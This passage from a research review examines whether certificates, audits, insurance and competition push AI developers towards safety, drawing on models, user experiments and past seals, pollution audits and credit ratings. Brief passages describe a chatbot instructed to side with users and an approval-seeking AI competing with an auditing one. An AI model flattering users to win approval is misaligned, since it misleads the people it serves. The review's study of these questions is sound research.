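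Zhang and colleagues assume that users draw no conclusions from a missing certificate. If users suspected the worst of every firm without one, as Grossman's buyers do, firms would have a stronger reason to upgrade and certify. Everyone in the model also buys from one of two firms, so it doesn't cover users who give up on AI altogether or markets with more than two competitors.

Most importantly for safety, the welfare figures cover only users and firms, so they leave out harm to third parties. That harm could be large even if both firms were high-quality, because a system can make fewer mistakes for its users without being any safer for other people.

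### Whether more competition makes products safer

In the simplest economic models of product safety, the number of competitors makes little difference. Buyers know the risks and pay less for a dangerous product, so firms have a reason to take care however many rivals they have. Trout reviews later research and finds that more realistic models give mixed results. Firms tend to fall further short of the right level of care when buyers can see less of a product's safety.

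A good reputation can make up for some of what buyers cannot see. But in the models Trout reviews, reputation works less well as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. A likely reason is that a firm with many close rivals earns less on each customer, so it has less to lose from a bad name. This weakens one reason for hope about AI companies, that they sell year after year and want customers to return.

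More rivals can also discourage safety research, because much of it costs the same however many users a company has. Suppose a project costs $10 million and makes a product worth $1 more to each user. A company with 20 million users would find it worthwhile. If five companies shared those users equally, the project would be worth only $4 million to each, and none would do it alone. If the results were easy to copy, each company would have even less reason to pay.

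Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety than is worthwhile for society. When products are close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can win many customers from a rival, so part of a firm's gain is only the rival's loss. Economists call this business stealing. When products are very different, each firm behaves more like a monopoly and may spend too little on safety.

An improvement wins customers from rivals only if those customers notice it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if AI firms compete mostly on what users can easily observe, stronger competition may push them to improve speed, convenience and price rather than reliability. A firm might then spend too much on features that make its product look safe and too little on preventing rare failures.

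Thin profits can also lead firms to take less care. Trout describes a model in which a firm can go bankrupt from poor sales or from the cost of an accident. If poor sales are the greater danger, the firm spends too little on care, since that money could help it survive until next year. Trout also cites studies finding that firms with low margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

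In these models, when firms can prove their safety through disclosure or outside checks, making them more liable sometimes raises welfare and sometimes lowers it. The models therefore do not settle how certification and liability should be combined. The real-world evidence is also mixed. On harm to outsiders, Trout cites a 1986 study that found more pollution control in industries with fewer firms, and a later study that contradicts it.

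*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies some of these ideas to an AI supply chain. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the reputational damage or penalties.

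The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because an agency with fewer costly accidents can take business from the others. Suppose five agencies offer similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training data. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency would then aim for about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise industry profits. This is not necessarily too much for society, because neither this comparison nor Tsoy's main welfare measure directly includes the harm accidents do to consumers.

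The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its safety work helps every agency, but it negotiates a separate fee with each and collects only part of the benefit. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay more for a safer model, but separate negotiations don't achieve this. A compulsory safety level for the provider or the agencies would raise investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or discourage the agencies from using the model.

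The agencies do well on safety for a different reason than the successful firms in Zhang and colleagues' model. Accidents cost an agency money directly, so it has a reason to prevent them even if no customer can judge its chatbot beforehand. Tsoy's analysis covers only smaller errors, not catastrophic risks, for which a firm's lost reputation would be a poor measure of the damage.

### Users who stop checking

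The models above treat each user's choice as a single purchase. Other models use evolutionary game theory to follow users and developers over time. In these models, people copy others who are doing better instead of working out the best strategy in advance, so successful behaviour spreads.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents an early model of this kind, with users, developers and regulators. Developers choose whether to build safe systems, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules properly or cut corners. The regulators may be private audit firms as well as government bodies, so the model is also relevant to certifiers.

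A regulator in the model receives a payoff of 4 whenever someone adopts an AI system, and enforcing properly reduces its payoff by 0.5. If users adopt whether or not the regulator enforces properly, enforcement only lowers its payoff, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Raising the fine for unsafe developers does not help, because regulators don't impose it.

Paying regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers only sometimes helps. Once developers become safe, regulators can no longer earn the bonus, so they cut corners again and unsafe systems return. In some runs of the model, this cycle continued indefinitely.

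Alalawi and colleagues got better results when users adopted AI only if the regulator had a good reputation. If developers are safe, a careful regulator then earns 4 and spends 0.5, while a careless one earns nothing. In simulations with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, this could produce safe systems that everyone used. It failed when enforcement cost 5, because even a regulator trusted by every user would lose 1 by enforcing the rules. Thorough audits of advanced AI are expensive, so this may be an obstacle in practice.

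These discerning users need to know which regulators are good, and that may be as hard as knowing which AI systems are safe. They also choose only whether to use AI and cannot switch to a safer developer, so the model does not show whether a certificate wins customers.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with a developer repeatedly and for whom each check reduces their payoff. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some check every time and leave if the developer proves unsafe. A more trusting group checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, these users lose less than half as much to checking as those who check every time. A distrustful group instead checks less often once it has seen three unsafe rounds.

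In one version of the model, being unsafe is more profitable only when more than about 89 per cent of users never check, assuming everyone starts out as a customer. A developer earns 4 per round from each user. A safe developer spends 0.5 of that on safety and keeps 3.5. An unsafe developer instead pays a penalty of 0.1, so it keeps 3.9 per round from each user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 per round from that user.

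Developers will therefore keep building safe systems if about one user in nine checks, but each user is better off leaving the checking to others. When the cost of checking was low in this version of the model, developers stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the market moved back and forth between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to a user, most users stopped checking, developers then became unsafe, and eventually most users stopped using AI.

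A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers building safe systems even if nobody checks. But if unsafe systems harm their users, a market with unsafe developers and no users is also stable, whatever the penalty, because users won't try unsafe systems and developers won't pay for safety while they have no customers. A market that has lost users' trust may therefore fail to regain it even after the law becomes strict.

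Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe development then persisted at higher checking costs, though it still collapsed at a cost of 2 when users and developers experimented only 1 per cent of the time. When they experimented 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers remained safe at that cost. Experimenting helps because it keeps a mixture of strategies in use, including some checking.

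These results support cheap, readable audits and certificates, which make checking easier. But in the model, a user who checks learns immediately whether the system is safe, whereas real users could check for years without seeing a rare failure. If they check a certificate instead, they depend on the certifier, which may cut corners as the regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model do.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines direct competition between an AI that seeks its users' approval and one that audits every request for possible harm. The auditing AI asks more questions and sometimes refuses, so it seems less helpful at first. As users hear about one another's experiences, the approval-seeking AI's failures gradually become common knowledge.

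Under some assumptions about how readily people listen to others, the audited AI almost always takes over once its adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, users drift back to the approval-seeking AI. But if the audit measures the wrong harms, or the harm comes later than users can see, the community may become stuck with a system that makes it worse off. A certified product's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its certificate measures the right things.

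### A simulated market for AI insurance

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days. Every three days, the firms could buy AI services from one of four vendors, subject to their existing contracts. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions based on their finances, their recent losses and what similar firms were doing. The researchers estimated the risks by having an AI agent do office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and converting its mistakes into financial losses.

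The researchers simulated the market three times with insurance and three times without, using matching starting conditions. On average, 84.38 per cent of firms were using AI at the end with insurance, compared with 74.97 per cent without. There were 4 bankruptcies in total across the three runs with insurance and 13 across the three without. The sample is small, but adoption was higher with insurance in all three pairs, by between 5.9 and 13.4 percentage points.

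Insurance mainly made firms adopt AI sooner. The gap in adoption averaged between 26 and 30 percentage points over the whole period, much wider than at the end. Firms with insurance also signed longer contracts with their AI vendors. As a group, they paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims, so the insurance cost them a net $3.1 million.

The simulation does not measure whether insurance makes AI safer, because each vendor's level of risk was fixed. The most expensive vendor had a risk factor of 0.62, while the two cheapest had factors of 1.05 and 1.10. Vendors could not improve their safeguards to earn their customers lower premiums, or neglect those safeguards because an insurer would pay. Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard constant, so buyers could not become more careless after taking out a policy.

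The simulation also does not test insurance as a signal, because buyers took out the policies themselves and vendors could not offer insurance to show that their products were safe. Insurers charged more to cover riskier vendors, which could steer buyers towards safer ones. In the runs with insurance, the two vendors with the lowest risk factors had the largest market shares, but they also had the best reputations, so this result alone does not show that insurance increased their shares.

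If the risk per user stays the same, wider adoption means more accidents. Judging by the final figures, about 13 per cent more firms were exposed to AI failures when insurance was available. The simulation counts only the losses of the firms using AI. Insurance could therefore make these firms more secure while increasing the total harm to outsiders.

### What simulated users can tell us

Some of the insurance results were partly built into the simulation. Yuan and colleagues gave each firm a panic score and set it to rise sharply after an uninsured loss and fall after a paid claim. The much lower panic with insurance largely follows from these rules. The size of the effect on adoption also depends in part on these settings.

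A simulation that uses language models to make decisions doesn't need a rule for every choice, but the models may not choose as people would. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a simplified race between AI companies. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance by 1, or unsafely and advance by 1.5. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff in that round, and its only drawback is a risk that builds up and may cause harm later. Leading language models followed more extreme policies in this game than people did. A simulated market of such models could therefore swing further towards safety or recklessness than a real one. The same could be true of the trust game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), where language models play the users, developers and regulators.

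Models with simple written rules have the opposite problem, since their users do only what the researchers thought of. They can still reveal a gap in an argument. Someone who believed that honest certificates must lead firms to sell safer AI would have to explain why the firms in Zhang and colleagues' example do not. The model cannot provide the real value of λ₀, however. Its market stays low-quality when one user in five recognises quality unaided and becomes high-quality when three in five do, and only research on actual users can show which share is closer to the real one.

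## What users do when shown a certificate

A certificate gives developers a reason to be safe only if users respond to it. Researchers usually test this by describing an AI system, telling some people it is certified, and asking how much they trust it and whether they would use it. Fewer researchers have made people choose with money at stake. These experiments give some idea of how people react, but they do not measure the share of users who can recognise quality, which Zhang and colleagues' model depends on.

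### Experiments in which certificates raised trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched the census. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate with 35 criteria, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively.

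These gains are modest. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes systems without it. The true effect may be smaller, because the same people gave both ratings and no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Comparing separate groups of people reduces this problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind on a made-up label for trustworthy AI. The first two used 128 and 232 volunteers, mostly from Germany, who imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with AI. On a seven-point scale, a simple label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. The effect was smaller in the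 third, which used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. Their average intention was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it. The label worked about as well for music recommendations as for job applications.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". Uncertified products in a real market do not normally announce this, so part of the difference between the groups may be a reaction to the announcement.

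Everyone in the third experiment also rated a second AI system, which had no label. People who could compare it with a labelled system rated it about 0.3 points lower than the others did, both for competence and for their intention to use it. A certificate may therefore take customers away from uncertified rivals, including safe ones that cannot afford to apply.

Buyers also reacted to missing certificates in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), a market experiment unrelated to AI in which they could buy from either of two sellers. When quality was relatively low and neither seller showed a certificate, people bought less often than in a market where certificates did not exist. When quality was higher, more than 90 per cent bought whether or not they saw a certificate. If AI users behave like these buyers, developers have more reason to seek certification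 than Zhang and colleagues' model implies, at least where users see a real risk of a bad product.

### What patients look for on a label

A certificate competes for attention with everything else a user learns about a product. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and said, for each pair, which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The researchers varied eight items on the labels, and the table shows by how many percentage points each one changed the probability that patients would choose a device.

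| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Shows high accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions oversight by the patient's clinician | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions the advantage over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Asks before sharing data, instead of letting patients opt out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
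| Reports external validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Promises proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Regulatory approval did most for trust, but three other items did more to make patients choose the device for their own care. Every label described some kind of safety audit, and the differences in effect between the kinds were too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that patients hardly cared whether the company looked for faults in advance or reacted to them afterwards, not that they were indifferent to safety. Mentioning approval also did far more for trust than saying that the device had passed external validation, so patients responded much more to approval itself than to details of how thoroughly anyone had checked the device.

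Approval also had a larger effect on patients with high reading health literacy. It made them 19.9 points more likely to choose a device for their own care, compared with 5.8 points for those with low literacy. Nearly four in five participants had a university degree, so the averages in the table may be too high for the general public.

In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time. Mentioning regulatory approval roughly doubled the odds that patients would agree more strongly that the label gave them all the information they needed, but it had no clear effect on whether they said the label helped them decide. An approval mark might therefore discourage some people from looking for more information.

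### Experiments in which certificates made little difference

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants found seals for verification hardest to understand but also wanted them most.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, compared it with an ordinary certificate. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest for them. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance. A second had one with a certificate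 from TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, and a third had one that was said to come with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

| | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | €51,700 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,500 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,000 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
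| Human adviser | €59,700 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. The verified adviser's median is €15,000 higher than that of the adviser with no assurance, but its average is only about €4,300 higher. Many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different answers could move the median a long way. But the experiment does not show that certificates have no effect. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the TÜV certificate could have lowered the average investment by up to about €5,000 or raised it by up to about €10,000.

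Assurance made people feel they knew more about the adviser. They rated their understanding of the adviser at 3.3 out of 5 when it was verified and 2.95 when it had no assurance, although the researchers had told them little about how verification works.

The researchers then told half the participants that their investments had gained 10 per cent a year, and the other half that they had lost 3 per cent a year. Participants rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7 after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, even though they had read that market conditions were partly responsible. Before participants heard the result, the ratings for the three AI advisers were all between 4.4 and 4.5.

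Experience seems to outweigh certificates in other settings too. *Certified But Imperfect*, the company OwnYourAI's summary of a research paper, describes an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but these effects shrank once they had used the system. Relying on experience is sensible when it is a good guide to quality, but not when the danger is a rare disaster.

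### Why the results differ

The descriptions of the certificates may explain part of the difference. Participants in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues read that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had checked their adviser against the necessary standards, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. The second description would be accurate for most certificates, but it may have removed much of the reassurance.

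Another possible explanation is that a certificate adds little when people already trust a product. Scharowski and colleagues' results fit this explanation because trust rose more for high-stakes systems, which people trusted less to begin with. But the explanation does not account for the investment experiment, where trust in the adviser with no assurance was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

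The TÜV name is well known in Germany but made no clear difference, while the made-up label worked, so unfamiliarity with the seal doesn't fully explain the results either. Trust in the issuer mattered in the experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, but people who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general. If so, a more famous certifier would not necessarily persuade less trusting people.

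Most of these choices were also hypothetical, with no real inheritance or job at stake. People may pay less attention to a certificate under those conditions, which would make its effect look too small. The effect could also look too large, because people may say they would prefer a certified product when they don't have to act on that preference.

People's stated trust only partly predicts what they do. In the investment experiment, differences in trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between stated trust and behavior when it tested warnings, which are roughly the opposite of certificates. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a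 banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

The warning slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less likely to say they would use it again. But it had no clear effect on how strongly they believed they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. People can evidently change their opinion of an AI system without becoming less influenced by it.

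### What people choose when money is at stake

Erlei and colleagues' simulated AI market is a better test of behaviour because its 330 participants earned money for correct answers. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15 per cent. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. Some participants could see accuracy scores, which exposed two thirds of the lemons.

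The scores helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. But they did not make people use AI more often. A correct answer earned 30 coins. When six systems in ten were lemons, a participant could expect 13.5 coins per decision from picking a system blindly, 16.5 from deciding alone, and 19.5 from picking a system with a high score. The scores should therefore have persuaded many people to start using AI.

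Another 30 participants could see which system was good, but they handed over only about 58 per cent of their decisions and earned around 20 per cent less than if they had always used the good system. Even a perfect certificate may therefore help a developer win customers from other developers more than it helps win over people who prefer their own judgement.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value. People who chose personalised AI tended to bid too much, although the theory predicted that they would pay less than those who avoided it. These results are encouraging for developers who hope to charge more for safety, but real certificates rarely remove a risk completely. If a certificate only made leaks less likely, buyers would have to work out by how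 much before deciding what to pay.

A certificate that raises trust may not allow a developer to charge much more. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, trust was not clearly related to the amount. The first result suggests that greater trust might bring in new customers, an effect Erlei and colleagues did not find when they provided better information. But the survey compared people who already differed in how much they trusted AI, so it does not show what would happen if a certificate increased someone's trust.

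Buyers may also ignore a truthful label because they do not care about what it tells them. In *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers could not tell human-designed games from AI-designed ones. Telling them which was which did not change demand, and they still preferred the AI-designed games. A safety certificate could have just as little effect on customers who think the risk is small or will fall on someone else.

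### Whether users can tell a strict seal from a weak one

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a strict seal and a weak one, but the closest evidence suggests that many would struggle to tell the difference. In their second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues also tested a version of their label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. It raised trust in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, although the list gave no evidence of a more thorough assessment, since a lenient certifier could print the same one.

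The words on a label can also suggest more than the certifier has checked. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge AI that assists drivers. The choice of word did not affect their overall acceptance of the technology, their confidence in using it, or how much they blamed it when things went wrong. But people who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that the technology cares about human well-being, perhaps because their guidelines mentioned caring about ethical norms. They were also slightly more likely to think it would be easy to learn to use, but with eight such questions, one weak result could be chance. The experiment tested only the wording, since nobody saw a certificate.

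People often misread what a certificate covers. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. The security criteria covered what 11 of them had expected, but the "fair user interaction" criteria did so for only 2. Some worried that the label would encourage blind trust because it did not show how accurate a system was. In their survey, 81 per cent preferred AI with the label, but only 55 per cent thought it addressed their concerns about AI.

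Professionals can make similar mistakes. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or developed AI at work, about labels that rated AI models for accuracy, energy use and robustness. Robustness here meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs, but one interviewee took it to mean that a model rarely makes things up. Many liked how simple the labels were, and one called them "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Nearly half raised concerns about the bodies that might issue such labels, for example that someone could bribe or trick them.

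Having many seals to choose from makes the problem worse. WIK's *Trust in data processing* identifies 49 seals and certificates that might be relevant to small and medium-sized firms in Germany. Some require a complex and expensive assessment, while others are hard to judge at first sight. Firms often have to do their own research to tell whether a seal meets their needs, although seals are supposed to save them that work.

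If buyers cannot tell strict seals from weak ones, the lemons problem can occur among seals too, and developers will have little reason to pay for a strict one. Lins and colleagues report in *Why so skeptical* that consumers have become more sceptical of the seals on websites. This scepticism protects consumers from worthless seals but also makes reliable ones less valuable.

### What companies say they want and what they buy

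Surveys suggest that companies want outside checks. The British Standards Institution (BSI) cites FocalData research in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI sells such validation, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also does not show how much more these leaders would pay for a validated tool, or whether they would turn down a cheaper one without validation.

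BSI's own research suggests that many companies do little checking. Only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI, and 28 per cent knew which data sources their companies had used to train or deploy their AI models. Some companies may want outside validation because they lack the staff to check for themselves, while others may give safety a low priority.

Price and convenience can matter more to companies than assurance. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap.

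Airbnb may still have considered safety, since a company that downloads a model can test it and run it on its own computers. It also may not have had a certified alternative at a similar price. But its choice shows that a certificate has to compete with lower prices. If a company can get the same work from a certified model for $1 million a year or an uncertified one for $300,000, it will choose the certified one only if it values the certificate at $700,000 a year or more.

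## What older markets show about seals, auditors and insurers

Experiments show how people react when they first see a certificate, but not what happens to it over the years as companies learn how to get it and certifiers learn what is profitable. Other industries have relied on outside checks for decades, and in a few of them researchers have compared what the checker reported with the truth.

### Website seals

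In the late 1990s many people did not know which websites they could trust with their personal details. TRUSTe and other certifiers sold websites privacy seals to display on their registration and payment pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer. The study covered about half a million of the most visited websites and compared the certifiers' membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

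| | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, although about 19 in 20 of those with the seal were trustworthy. The seal appeared on 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites and 0.17 per cent of trustworthy ones.

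Part of the difference arose because sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and perhaps more reason to want a privacy seal. When Edelman looked only at such sites, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly called good sites untrustworthy. Overly harsh ratings alone would not explain why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it. But TRUSTe had a point about what SiteAdvisor measured, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do. A site could therefore meet the standard and still treat its visitors badly. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct expected more than it covered.

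TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict. Websites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and such certifiers earn nothing when they reject an applicant, as Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it didn't require any member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each recheck it allegedly skipped.

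The seal's early members had been more trustworthy. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in earlier years, so this shows only that worse sites joined, not that existing members became worse. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice, so the newcomers could profit from a reputation that sites such as Microsoft and eBay had helped to build.

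### What happened to the stricter seal

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked its applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though with such small numbers this could be luck. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that BBBOnLine members did worse than others, but that could also be chance.

The extra checking made the stricter seal slow to obtain. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed its privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. TRUSTe, whose seal was more lenient, stayed in business. Competition between certifiers did not raise standards in this case, although it can in Lizzeri's model.

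A strict seal can also favour established companies. BBBOnLine required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, which a new company may not have had time to build. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which sellers with seals could charge more without losing customers. If only older firms can get the seal, they can charge more than a newcomer that is just as reliable. An AI certificate that required years of incident records could put a careful start-up at the same disadvantage.

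### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year and report emissions to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years running.

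But factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to it for two years.

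| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | A second team made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

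Towards the end, the researchers also sent teams to remeasure pollution at some factories under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the teams found that only 41 per cent were. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a factory could pass without looking suspiciously clean, but the teams found only 19 per cent in that range.

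Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors.

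Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 per cent reduction. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell by almost half.

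Honest audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest factories, where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

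### Why the changes in Gujarat worked together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, leniency still wins auditors business, and rechecks have to outweigh that incentive. If the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements, even an auditor with no other reason to lie may invent them.

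There is some separate evidence on pay. When auditors under the new system began to earn more for accuracy, at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers did not randomize the timing of this change, but no similar jump occurred at factories outside the new system.

The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' own spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, although they consider these figures far from definitive.

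Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Factories now pay for the audits, but software picks the auditor. However, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019, and officials were reviewing the audit reports instead. Without rechecks, an auditor who takes a bribe is less likely to be caught, so the state-wide system may work less well than the experiment did. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them.

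### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the highest grade. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, the party being rated chooses and pays the rater.

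Moody's switched to charging bond issuers before S&P did, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would bring it higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy, where it had most to gain from being generous. This suggests the ratings were inflated, although a company may also share more private information with an agency it has hired. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared the ratings the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

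The consequences became clear when agencies rated securities made from bundles of home loans. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, most of the riskier American mortgages ended up in such securities, and most of the securities were rated investment grade, meaning fairly safe. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes remarks at a commission hearing that Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage securities triple-A in 2006, or more than 30 every working day. Those securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

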